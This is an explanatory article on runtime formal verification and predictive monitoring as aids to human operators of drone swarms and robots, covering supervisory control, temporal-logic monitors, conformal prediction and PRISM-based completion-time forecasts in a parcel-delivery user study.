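# Formal verification during operation as an aid to human operators of autonomous systems

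## Operators, autonomous systems and formal methods in operation

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for checking a system against a precise statement of what it should do. Engineers mostly apply them before a system goes into service, but researchers have also run such checks on autonomous systems, such as drones and mobile robots, during operation. These systems choose many of their own actions, but a human operator supervises them and can change their task, resources or mode of control. In some of this research, the operator receives the result of the check as a warning, a forecast or a recommendation.

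*A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, by Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, illustrates the operator's problem with a simulated delivery mission. Volunteers had six minutes and a budget of £2,000 to get 40 parcels from a hub to points on a map. The drones assign themselves to parcels, carry one at a time and return to recharge when their batteries become critically low. The operator uses two buttons to add or remove one drone at a time, and must keep between three and ten in use. More drones finish the deliveries sooner but cost more. Upkeep rises faster than the number of drones, so it is better to keep about seven throughout than to start with five and then increase to ten to catch up.

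Suppose an operator is deciding whether to add a drone after three minutes, when half the parcels have arrived. The basic display shows a map of the mission, the time left, the money spent and the percentage of the mission completed. The mission is probably behind schedule, although it looks on time at first, because each free drone takes the nearest remaining parcel and leaves the longer trips for the second half. One participant described making roughly this estimate, from the time left and the percentage completed, in the run without a forecast.

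No single drone's speed, heading or battery level would have corrected the mistake, because the answer depends on how all the remaining trips, recharges and reassignments fit together. *Successful Swarms*, the earlier paper by Gu, Hunt and colleagues that supplied the forecasting model, argues more generally that an operator who watches the status of individual robots cannot always tell whether the swarm will reach its goal. The second version of the display therefore adds an estimated completion time, shown in green if it is below six minutes, yellow if it is near six minutes and red if it is beyond. Each button also shows how pressing it would change the time and the cost. More participants finished in time with this display than with the basic one.

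### Supervisory control

The parcel operator never flies anything, and this kind of work is called supervisory control. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in defining it as a process in which a person interacts with a computer only intermittently, receiving feedback from the task and sending commands to it. In *Automation*, Sheridan splits the supervisor's job into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience.

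Cummings and colleagues describe the control of an uncrewed aircraft as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the navigation loop around it follows the route and avoids forbidden zones, and the outermost loop manages the mission. A separate loop, which runs less often, monitors the health of the whole system. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, and an operator who has to fly one aircraft by hand has little attention left for anything else. One person can therefore supervise many vehicles only if the automation reliably handles the inner loops.

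Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, gives several reasons for keeping a human operator. An operator can change a mission's objectives, reason about unfamiliar situations, correct failures and supply information that the swarm's sensors cannot pick up. Somebody also has to take responsibility for risky decisions. Barca reports a case in which one person supervised a mixed swarm of 174 ground and air vehicles.

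Designers can divide decisions between the operator and the computer in two main ways. Under management by consent, the computer proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, the computer announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time. Neither is always better, according to the evidence that Cummings and colleagues collected. In experiments with up to four drones, management by consent gave better performance and situational awareness than management by exception. But each approval adds to the operator's work, and operators who had to approve everything could do much worse under heavy workload. Management by exception helped with scheduling the high-level tasks of several drones.

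The danger of management by exception is that people stop checking the system, a form of over-reliance called automation bias. The US Army's Patriot missile system was running in this mode in Iraq, with about 15 seconds for a veto, when it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training, so a longer veto window alone might not have saved anyone.

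The parcel mission is looser than either scheme. The drones don't ask for approval or announce actions for the operator to veto, and the operator steps in when it seems necessary. Barca describes such an operator as "on the loop", whereas an operator "in the loop" takes part in low-level decisions. Barca adds that operators may have to move between the two roles. An operator on the loop has fewer decisions to make, but has to notice without being prompted when one is needed.

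### Formal methods before and during operation

A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough for a computer to check. "The robot should be safe around people" is too vague. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in Bristol that helps a person assemble a table by handing over the legs. The person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure must all be right before the handover. A specification for this would be something like "the robot never releases the leg unless all three conditions hold".

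Model checking is one way to find out whether a robot meets a specification such as "the robot never lets go while the person is looking elsewhere". The engineer writes a model of the robot's control logic, which lists the states the robot can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another. A program then works through every state the model can reach. If it finds one that violates the specification, it returns the sequence of steps that led there, so that the engineer can repair the fault. If it finds none, the specification holds for every course of events the model allows, whereas ordinary tests cover only those that somebody thought to try.

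However, the guarantee applies only to the model. If the real camera misjudges where the person is looking, the table leg can still land on their foot, even though the proof is valid. This is one reason to combine model checking with other evidence, and the table-assembly project combined formal verification with simulation-based testing.

Because flight times vary, no model of the parcel mission could prove that all 40 parcels will arrive in time, but a model can give the probability that they will. Probabilistic model checking computes this probability from a model with random behaviour, usually some form of Markov model, in which the current state fixes the chances of what comes next.

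All of this can happen before the first drone takes off, but it may be worth repeating in flight because conditions can differ from those assumed. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), another workshop report, states that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in the context it assumes, including the environment and the kinds of fault its makers had in mind. Autonomous systems work in places that change, sometimes abruptly, and even the hardware can break the assumptions. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris, whose engineers checked 20 requirements both before and during operation. Requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical equipment, and the checks during operation also caught faults that the researchers had planted.

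The parcel mission adds two more unknowns, the number of drones and the operator's behaviour. Each press of a button changes the swarm, so a check at design time would have to allow for every fleet size, every combination of battery levels and every moment at which the operator might change their mind. By the middle of a mission, most of this is known. There might be six drones in known places with known battery levels, and 17 parcels left. Gu and colleagues count this as an advantage of working at run time, because the real system has already made choices, such as which drone takes which parcel, that a model would otherwise have to leave open. However, the result applies only to the current situation, so the computer has to start again when the operator adds a drone.

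### Awareness, workload, usability and trust

Whether the notification helps depends on what it adds to the operator's understanding of events, or situation awareness. The standard account, which originated with the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides situation awareness into three levels. Perception is knowing what is there, such as six drones in the air and 17 parcels waiting. Comprehension is knowing what it means, for instance that two drones are about to turn back for charging, so only four are effectively at work. Projection is knowing what comes next, for instance that the last parcel will miss the deadline.

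Gu and colleagues pair this with a matching scale of agent transparency, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 to describe what a machine reveals about itself. The operator can see the swarm's immediate aims and intentions at level 1, its reasoning at level 2, and its predictions, such as a completion-time forecast, at level 3.

Transparency is a property of the display, and should not be confused with awareness, which is the operator's own understanding of the situation. An operator who adds a drone whenever the number turns red is responding to a level 3 display with very little comprehension. This works until the forecast is wrong, because the operator has no independent understanding to check it against.

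Experimenters can measure situational awareness directly by pausing a task and asking the operator questions. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) used this method with people working with a robot through an augmented-reality headset or a mobile device. At three points, the experimenters paused the robot, whited out the headset display and asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings, covering perception, comprehension and projection each time. Abioye and colleagues report no such questions in the parcel missions, so their experiments can show whether operators decide better with a forecast, but only indirectly whether they understand the situation better.

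Workload is the effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they performed. Workload matters here because a forecast gives the operator more to read, and an aid that improves decisions but exhausts the operator may not be worth having. Usability is how easy the interface is to use. Researchers measure it with the System Usability Scale (SUS), in which users agree or disagree with ten statements, giving a score from 0 to 100. Abioye and colleagues treat 68 and above as good. Neither questionnaire measures whether the information on the screen is correct, so an interface that displays wrong numbers could still score well on both.

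Trust is harder to measure. Designers want calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system is. Overtrust leads people to follow bad forecasts, and undertrust leads them to ignore good ones. Questionnaires record how much trust people report, but behaviour can be more informative. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) recorded both, using a trust rating from 1 to 7 and the share of time participants drove the robot themselves.

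A high trust rating does not by itself show that trust is well placed, because that also depends on how reliable the system is. To test this, experimenters have to vary the system's reliability and see whether people's reliance on it changes accordingly. Abioye and colleagues did this by replacing the forecast with random numbers in some runs. They also gave participants a 12-item trust questionnaire, but left the answers out of the analysis because they failed a test of internal consistency.

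### Verdict, forecast and advice

A check during operation can give an operator three kinds of output: a verdict on what has already happened, for example that a drone has left its route; a forecast of what will happen, perhaps with a probability; and advice on what to do about it.

Simple verdicts can save operators a lot of time. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, asked five experienced military drone operators to monitor simulated aircraft. At first the operators compared 13 health readings per aircraft with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time, and a check took five minutes. In a later version, the screen showed all the aircraft at once and marked each reading as intact, warning or fault, according to the range allowed at that stage of the flight. The check then took two minutes. The operators still took about three minutes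 to notice departures from the planned route, until another version added an alert for them and the delay fell to five seconds. The same five operators used the versions in order, at least a month apart, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but it can hardly explain the drop to five seconds, which happened only when the alert was added.

A verdict of this kind needs only the readings and a specification. A forecast also needs a model of how the system will behave, and any errors in that model carry over to the forecast. Advice also needs a ranking of outcomes. The buttons in the parcel mission show the seconds and pounds at stake but leave the choice to the operator. Abioye and colleagues suggest that a future version could tell operators when they have more drones than necessary and recommend cutting the number. To do that well, the computer would need to know how many pounds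 a second is worth, which the mission's instructions did not specify, and whether a commander wants the spare drones elsewhere.

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) uses an older scheme that divides automation into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Under this scheme, verdicts and forecasts are part of analysis, while advice is part of selection. If the computer also carries out its own advice once the operator agrees, this is management by consent.

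Verdicts, forecasts and advice also differ in how easily they can be checked afterwards. The mission log is usually enough to check a verdict. A forecast is harder to check because the operator may act on it. If an operator sees a red completion time, adds a drone and finishes with ten seconds to spare, the log shows a warning followed by a success, just as it would after a false alarm. Advice is harder still to check, because the log records only the outcome of the option the operator chose.

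## Monitors that check a running system and warn early

In runtime verification, a program called a monitor compares the events of a running system with a specification. This works even without a model of the system (Bollig, 2026, *Runtime Verification*). A basic monitor mostly reports trouble after it has happened. To warn earlier, it has to predict what the system will do, using either a model of the system or a predictor trained on recorded runs.

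### Traces and temporal logic

A monitor reads a trace, which is a list of events in the order they happened. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) gives the example of a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. It drives to five waypoints and measures the radiation at each. After a green reading it carries on, but after an orange or red one it should return to the entry point and abort the mission. A trace might begin "move to waypoint 1, green, move to waypoint 2, red".

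Engineers often write specifications for traces in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". In the notation that Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) set out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, X means "at the next step", F means "now or at some later step", and G means "at every step from now on". Three formulas for the rover could be:

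- F complete: at some point, the rover completes the mission.
- G (red → X home): after every red reading, the very next event is the command to return to the entry point.
- G (red → F abort): after every red reading, an abort follows sooner or later.

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a monitor has observed only the beginning of one. Its verdict is "true" if the formula holds however the trace continues, "false" if the formula is violated however the trace continues, and "unknown" otherwise.

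### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor can rewrite its formula after each event so that the formula always describes what the rest of the trace must satisfy. With G (red → X home), a green reading leaves the formula unchanged, and a red reading changes it to "home now, and G (red → X home) afterwards". If the next event is the command to return, the first half is satisfied and only the original formula remains. If the next event is a move to waypoint 3, the first half is false, so the whole formula is false and the monitor raises the alarm.

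Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, proved that this method, called formula progression, gives exactly the right verdicts if the monitor also detects every formula that has become trivially true or trivially false. For example, "the next reading is red or the next reading is not red" is true before the reading arrives, but a monitor with only basic rules for simplifying formulas will report "unknown" until then. Designers of practical monitors often accept such delays because the full check is slow.

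The other way is to compile the formula into a state machine in advance. For G (red → X home), three states are enough: no return due, return due, and violated. The first two have the verdict "unknown" and the third has "false". No state has the verdict "true", because a red reading could always come later.

A program can compile an arbitrary formula into a monitor. As *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) describes, it first builds one automaton that accepts the traces satisfying the formula and another that accepts the traces violating it. For each point the two automata can reach, it then checks whether each could still accept some continuation. The verdict is "true" if only the first could, "false" if only the second could, and "unknown" if both could. Finally, the program merges the automata into a single machine with one verdict per state, so handling an event during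 the mission only requires looking up the next state. The merged machine can be enormous, doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), but short formulas like the rover's avoid this problem.

Bollig shows that a verdict of "true" or "false" is permanent because it holds for every possible continuation of the run. If the recorded events are correct, operators don't need to worry that the monitor will withdraw an alarm.

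### What a finite trace can settle

A formula such as G (red → X home) is called a safety property. Any violation shows up after finitely many events, but no finite trace can prove that the rover will obey forever. F complete is the reverse, a guarantee property. One completed mission satisfies it permanently, but no finite trace can refute it, because the rover could still complete the mission later.

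G (red → F abort) is worse, because no finite trace can settle it either way. At any point, the rover could still take a red reading and never abort, or it could abort and never take another red reading. Amjad and colleagues make the same point about the rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement, and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for it. This is awkward because the formula is a very natural way to write a safety rule. Replacing "eventually" with "next" makes the rule easy to monitor, but also forbids harmless events between the reading and the abort.

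"The mission will succeed" usually has the form F complete, so a basic monitor can report success only once the operator can already see it, and can never report failure. A deadline helps a little. In the parcel mission described earlier, "all 40 parcels arrive within six minutes" becomes false if a parcel is still missing after six minutes. But the specification allows 20 deliveries in the last second, so even if 20 parcels are still missing then, the monitor stays at "unknown" until the deadline.

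Some monitors can report more than "unknown". Amjad and colleagues describe a variant of LTL with provisional verdicts, under which the rule about red readings would be "presumably false" while an abort is outstanding and "presumably true" once it has happened. These verdicts can change repeatedly and carry no guarantee. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) instead proposes a monitor that makes a probabilistic prediction with a confidence score. The prediction is certain to become correct eventually, after which the confidence grows without limit. However, this guarantee sets no time limit for the prediction to become correct, and an operator usually has a deadline.

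### Looking ahead with a model

A basic monitor treats every sequence of events as possible, even one in which the rover reads red, aborts and then completes the mission anyway. A predictive monitor uses a model of the rover to rule out such sequences, so it can raise the alarm as soon as every continuation the model allows violates the specification.

Suppose that in a simplified model, the rover visits the five waypoints one by one and completes the mission if every reading is green. After an orange or red reading, it has to return to the entry point and abort. The table shows the verdict on F complete at each step of a short trace.

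| Event | Endings the model still allows | Verdict without the model | Verdict with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Move to waypoint 1 | Complete or abort | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2. Green | Complete or abort | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3. Move to waypoint 2 | Complete or abort | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4. Red | Abort | Unknown | False |
| 5. Return to entry point | Abort | Unknown | False |
| 6. Abort | None, the mission is over | Unknown | False |

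The predictive monitor reaches a verdict at event 4, two events before the abort. The basic monitor never reaches one, even after the abort, because it lacks the information that an abort ends the mission.

Predictive Varanus, built by Ferrando and colleagues, has two components. The first is an existing tool called Varanus, which checks each event against a model of the rover written in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation for the order in which events can occur. If the model does not allow the event, Varanus rejects the trace. Otherwise the event goes on to the second component, the predictive monitor, which returns "false" if no future the model still allows would satisfy the formula, and "true" if none would violate it.

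An operator should take "false" to mean that the rover is behaving as designed but the mission will miss its goal, and a rejection to mean that the rover has stopped behaving as designed, so the model's predictions no longer apply. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between a design-time model of the environment and the real world. Varanus can detect a gap only if it leads to an event that the model forbids. A rover stuck in rubble may produce no events, and Varanus cannot detect their absence as a fault if the model specifies the order of events but not their timing.

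A model can also help a monitor deduce events that it cannot observe. Bollig gives several small examples with a hidden error. In one system, the visible events change shortly after the error, so the monitor can infer what happened. In another, faulty and healthy runs look identical forever, so no monitor could tell them apart. In a third, a visible change always follows the error but can take arbitrarily long, so a correct monitor will detect every fault, but not within any fixed time.

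### The rover tests

Ferrando and colleagues tested Predictive Varanus on 27 runs of the rover mission. They measured the gain as the number of events from the monitor's verdict to the event that made the outcome explicit. When the rover met dangerous radiation, the monitor reported, two events before the abort, that the rover would neither complete the mission nor cover all the waypoints. There was no gain on an invalid trace, in which the rover carried on after a red reading, because Varanus rejected the first illegal event when it occurred.

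The largest gain was eight events, on a mission without any hazard, where the monitor confirmed early that the rover would cover all five waypoints. That gain is measured against the end of the mission. A basic monitor would reach the same verdict at the same event, once all five moves are in the trace, because the formula requires only a move to each waypoint. The two-event gains for failure, however, depend on the model, since a basic monitor would never have ruled out completion.

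The verdict on whether every hazardous reading leads to an abort became "true" one event before the abort. This is puzzling, because if the model guaranteed an abort after every such reading, the verdict should have been "true" from the start of the mission. Presumably the model allows some other course until the rover turns back.

Monitoring took 1.84 milliseconds per event on average, of which Varanus accounted for only 0.19. However, the rover's model is small. On artificial models with many connections between states, the total time per event rose from about 0.3 milliseconds with 10 states to 66 with 100 states and more than 700 with 200. Preparing the monitor for the largest model took about six and a half minutes. That delay hardly matters before the mission, but an operator who changes the mission halfway through may need a new model and have to wait while the monitor is prepared again.

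### What a lead of two events is worth

Ferrando and colleagues do not convert the lead from events into seconds. For the rover, the lead covers the drive back to the entry point, and how long that takes depends on the size of the store. They also ran artificial traces in which the outcome was fixed at one event and became visible only after a forced sequence of others. With one forced event the lead was two events, and with 20 it was 21. The monitor is therefore most useful for systems whose outcome is fixed long before it becomes visible.

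The lead time helps little if the operator can already predict the outcome, and anyone who knows the rover's rules can tell from a red reading that the mission is about to end. The verdict would help more if the operator were supervising ten rovers, or if the rules were too complicated for the consequence of a reading to be obvious. The operator could then send a second rover to the remaining waypoints while the first was still driving back. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the verdict on coverage would be useful to an operator or for replanning, but did not test it with people.

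This kind of monitor reports "false" only when every future its model allows leads to the failure. If the model includes everything the operator could do, the warning always comes too late to prevent the failure, and the operator can only limit the damage. If the model leaves the operator out, the operator may still be able to prevent the failure, but the monitor has not checked which action would do so. A warning that failure is likely but still avoidable requires a probability, which this kind of model does not supply.

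### Checking the monitor itself

A monitor is also a program, and a bug could stop it from raising an alarm. Ferrando and colleagues checked that their monitor returned the expected verdicts on test traces. Amjad and colleagues went further with the theory of monitoring and confirmed all their results with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. But programmers could still make mistakes when turning the theory into working code.

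In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) closes this gap by writing the monitor in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the proofs are about the same code that runs. The monitor is for people who work alongside a robot, for instance in assembly. It compares the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed and the force between them with fixed thresholds, and it also reads an emergency signal. From these it assigns one of four risk levels, each with its own response: continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop. Excessive speed raises a "safe" situation to "warning" even when the person is far enough away, and excessive force raises it to "danger".

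Rashid proved three main theorems. The monitor never chooses an action the safety policy forbids at the current risk level. It lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the risk level is "safe". It always chooses the mildest action the policy permits, so it does not stop the robot when slowing down would be enough. These theorems are not mathematically deep, because the monitor picks its action from a fixed list with one entry per risk level. The benefit is that there is no separate implementation that could differ from the proved version.

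The proofs cover only the steps from the measurements to the chosen action, so they don't protect against a faulty sensor, just as the table-assembly robot's proof didn't protect against camera errors. The theorems also hold for every choice of thresholds, including a warning distance of one millimetre, so an engineer has to justify the thresholds separately. Rashid ran the monitor on seven constructed situations and has not yet connected it to a physical robot or live sensors. The monitor evaluates each situation separately and does not predict the next one. Its output is meant for the robot's controller. If a supervisor received it as a warning instead, the proofs would not cover whether the supervisor noticed it or reacted in time.

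### Learned predictors with statistical guarantees

Nobody can prove that a camera will always measure distance correctly, or that a neural network will always predict a drone's path correctly, but engineers can record how wrong they have been and allow for errors of that size. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) used it in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* to build a predictive monitor that needs no model of the system.

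Lindemann and colleagues write their specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as distance and speed. In this logic, each run has a robustness, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. If a drone must stay at least 10 metres from a mast for the next 20 seconds, the robustness can be its smallest distance from the mast in that time, minus 10. They require every formula to have a time limit, so that a finite stretch of flight is always enough to determine whether the formula holds.

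Suppose engineers have trained a neural network to predict the drone's path and have kept 99 recorded flights out of the training data. For each of these flights, they calculate how far the network overestimated the robustness. They sort the 99 errors and, for a confidence of 95%, take the 95th smallest. If that error is 3 metres and the network predicts a robustness of 5 metres on a new flight, the monitor subtracts 3 and reports a margin of at least 2 metres. If the network predicts 1 metre, the result is minus 2, so the monitor cannot rule out a violation and can warn the operator.

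This works because the new flight's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking when the errors are sorted together, as long as the new flight comes from the same source as the recorded ones. In general, with k recorded flights and an accepted failure probability δ, the margin C is the error at rank (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The guarantee is then:

P(predicted robustness − actual robustness ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

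With fewer than 19 recorded flights, the rank required for 95% confidence is higher than the number of errors, so the method gives no usable margin. With enough flights, the margin is valid however bad the neural network is, but a poor predictor produces a large margin, which means the monitor can rarely rule anything out.

The 95% probability is an average over all new flights and all sets of recorded flights that engineers might have collected. It is not guaranteed for a particular subset, such as flights in gusty wind or flights that the monitor has declared safe. If the monitor declares only one flight in ten safe, the permitted 5% of errors could all be among those flights, and half of its safe verdicts could be wrong.

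The guarantee may also cover only a single check, whereas an operator relies on the monitor throughout a mission. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) distinguish a guarantee for one randomly chosen moment of a run from a stronger one that holds for all moments at once. Their monitor estimates distances and similar quantities from camera images, which addresses part of the sensor problem that Rashid leaves open. It checks the recent past and makes no forecast. One round of calibration covers every specification that combines building blocks from a fixed set using "and" and "or", so an operator can switch between these specifications during deployment without recalibrating the monitor.

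Some monitors for learned robot controllers offer a different guarantee, which limits false alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, a 2026 paper on two-armed robots, sets the alarm threshold from normal runs alone. It uses each run's highest anomaly score, so the guarantee applies to whole runs and limits alarms to at most a chosen share of normal ones. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the monitor catches, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet it.

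All these guarantees assume that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order in which the runs were collected carries no information. The paper on two-armed robots lists changes that break this assumption: a different environment, worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operator behaviour. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that no recordings of unfamiliar tasks are available when the threshold is set, so its false-alarm limit is not formally guaranteed for those tasks. Operator behaviour is a particular problem for a monitor meant to advise people, because its warnings may change how operators act, and new runs may then differ from those recorded before it was installed.

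*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes an extension of the method that widens the margin enough to cover any new conditions within a stated statistical distance of the old ones. Somebody has to choose that distance before knowing how conditions will change. If it is too small, the guarantee fails without any sign on the operator's display. If it is large, the monitor will warn about many flights that would have gone well.

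## Forecasts from a probabilistic model updated during a mission

Predictive formal modelling (PFM) computes the probability that a drone swarm will finish its mission in time. While the drones are flying, a program repeatedly builds a probabilistic model from the swarm's current state and recalculates this probability. The parcel operator can therefore see that the mission is probably running late, even when a monitor that reports failure only once every possible future leads to it would still show nothing. Gu and colleagues published the first version in 2023, and Abioye and colleagues revised it for their user study.

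### Continuous-time Markov chains

Both versions model the mission as a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC). A CTMC consists of a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a rate for each possible transition from one state to another. If a transition has rate λ and no other transition competes with it, the probability that it happens within time t is:

P(transition within t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

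The average wait is 1/λ. If a drone takes 20 seconds on average to cross a region, the rate λ is 0.05 per second, and the chance that it crosses within 20 seconds is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%.

Often several transitions are possible from the same state, and whichever happens first determines the next state. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that the probability of a transition happening first is its rate divided by the total rate of all the possible transitions. If the drone also fails at a rate of 0.0005 per second, or once in 2,000 seconds of flight, the chance that it fails before it leaves the region is 0.0005 / 0.0505, or about 1%.

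### The drone model

A drone's position and battery charge vary continuously, but a CTMC needs separate states, so Gu and colleagues divide both into a few levels. They represent the map as a hub surrounded by seven rings. A drone delivering a parcel in the third ring passes through the first and second, and returns the same way. The model includes an extra state wherever the drone has to turn, to account for the time turning takes.

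In the model, a drone's battery is high, mid, low or critical, and it drains whenever the drone is away from the hub. A critical battery has just enough charge to get the drone back to the hub from anywhere. When a drone turns back with a critical battery, its parcel goes back on the list. Each ring also has a background failure rate for collisions and other hazards.

The last component, the allocator, applies the drones' nearest-first rule ring by ring. The model therefore needs only the number of parcels left in each ring, not their exact addresses. With 17 parcels left, these counts might be [0, 0, 4, 5, 3, 3, 2], and the mission is complete when all seven are zero.

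Abioye and colleagues added a fifth battery level, "full", and a more realistic distribution of delays. They also removed the failures so that the unexpected loss of a drone would not stress participants.

### Asking PRISM for a probability

The software that analyses the model is PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. The user describes the model in PRISM's own language and then asks questions about it in a temporal logic. For the parcel mission, the question is:

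P=? [ F≤T all delivered ]

P stands for "probability", and "=?" means that PRISM should compute its value. F is the "now or at some later step" operator from LTL, and "≤T" adds a deadline. The full query means "What is the probability that the drones will have delivered all the parcels within T seconds from now?" Without the deadline, PRISM would compute the probability that they ever finish. Replacing "=?" with "≥0.99" would make the answer yes or no.

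The mission itself runs in HARIS, a browser-based swarm simulator that stands in for real drones. Each forecast takes four steps:

1. HARIS records the number of parcels left in each ring and every drone's location, battery level and current task.
2. A program called Sim2PRISM turns this record into a PRISM model that starts from the current state.
3. PRISM analyses the model while the mission continues.
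4. HARIS shows the result to the operator.

The forecast takes past delays into account automatically, because a late mission simply has more parcels left at the same moment.

### State explosion

PRISM can compute the probability exactly by examining every state of the model, but the number of states grows very fast with the number of drones. Gu and colleagues counted the states for a small mission with five parcels, all in the nearest ring.

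| Drones | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 79,000 | 280,000 |
| 3 | 4.8 million | 24 million |
| 4 | 270 million | 1.8 billion |
| 5 | 12 billion | 97 billion |

Every situation of one drone can occur together with every situation of the others, so each extra drone multiplies the total number of states by between 40 and 75. This growth is called state explosion. Extra parcels matter much less. With a single drone, each additional parcel in the nearest ring adds only 120 states.

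The exact check took almost three days with four drones, and with five it ran out of memory. Gu and colleagues could use exact results only for a much smaller model, which follows one drone on one delivery and has at most 113 states. They computed these results in advance for each ring and each usable battery level. The model treats failures as independent, so the program multiplies the drones' individual probabilities to find the chance that all current deliveries succeed.

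### Statistical model checking

For the whole mission, PRISM estimates the probability by simulating the model many times, with random delays drawn according to the rates, and calculating the share of runs in which all the parcels arrive before the deadline. This method, called statistical model checking, needs little memory because it never builds the full set of states. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, write that it works particularly well for Markov chains and questions with a finite time limit, and the parcel mission involves both.

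Sampling took less than a second with four drones. Gu and colleagues repeated the estimate 100 times for each number of drones, and even the worst result was within 2% of the exact answer. They could make this comparison only for tiny missions, because nobody can compute the exact answer for seven drones and 40 parcels.

However, there is a general bound on the sampling error that also covers large missions. According to PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking*, a page of the program's manual, the number of runs N needed for an error of at most ε, except with probability δ, is:

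N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), limiting the error to 0.05 requires 738 runs, limiting it to 0.02 requires 4,612 and limiting it to 0.01 requires 18,445. Halving the maximum error requires four times as many runs. The number of runs does not depend on the size of the model, although each run takes longer when there are more drones.

The bound is more cautious than necessary. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval instead in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2025). This method needs at most 9,701 runs for an error of 0.01. They also found that many tools, including PRISM with its default settings, use methods that can be wrong more often than the stated confidence allows.

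PRISM's default margin of error can be misleading for probabilities close to 0 or 1, because it is calculated from the variation between simulated runs. If all 100 runs succeed, there is no variation, so the margin is zero. Yet a mission with a 97% chance of success would produce 100 successes in a row about one time in 20. *Confidence Intervals*, a help page for the model checker UPPAAL, mentions a better rule of thumb for this case, under which 30 successes in a row show with 95% confidence that the probability is at least 0.9. Showing with the same confidence that it is at least 0.99 would take about 300.

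### The displayed completion time

The first version of the display showed the probability of success as a percentage, with a colour between green and red. In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance* (2024), the first report on the user study, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues explain that they switched to showing a time because participants might have found a probability hard to interpret. The program runs the PRISM query for different values of T to find the one at which the probability of success reaches 0.99. It adds this T to the current time and displays the sum as the "estimated completion time".

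The label is misleading because the displayed time is a cautious upper bound. If the model is right and the operator does not intervene, the mission will finish before that time in 99 cases out of 100, and often well before it.

Suppose that three minutes into the mission, half of the simulated runs finish within another 170 seconds and 99% finish within another 200. The display will show the 99% figure, 6 minutes 20 seconds, which is past the deadline, but the chance of finishing on time may well be almost 80%. An operator who reads the number as the expected finish time will think that the mission is about to fail.

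How far the bound lies above the average depends heavily on the distribution of delays. Under the exponential formula, a drone that has been crossing a region for 19 seconds is no more likely to finish in the next second than one that has just entered it, so very short and very long crossings are common. Abioye and colleagues found in preliminary tests that their simulated drones did not behave this way. They replaced each transition with a chain of four shorter ones, each at four times the original rate. The total delay then follows an Erlang distribution, which has the same average but fewer extreme values.

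For a step that takes 20 seconds on average, the exponential formula gives a 0.99 probability of completion when exp(−t/20) = 0.01, so t = 20 × ln 100, or about 92 seconds. The four-stage delay reaches the same probability after about 50 seconds. The relative difference is smaller, but still large, when a drone makes ten such steps in a row.

| | Average | 0.99 point, exponential | 0.99 point, four-stage Erlang |
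|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 20 s | 92 s | 50 s |
| Ten steps | 200 s | 376 s | 281 s |

With the original delays, the display would have led operators to use many more drones than necessary. Even with the revised delays, it encourages some overspending. One participant reported adding and removing drones to keep the displayed time near six minutes. If the model is right, this strategy almost always meets the deadline, but the operator will usually finish early and pay for more drones than were needed to finish on time.

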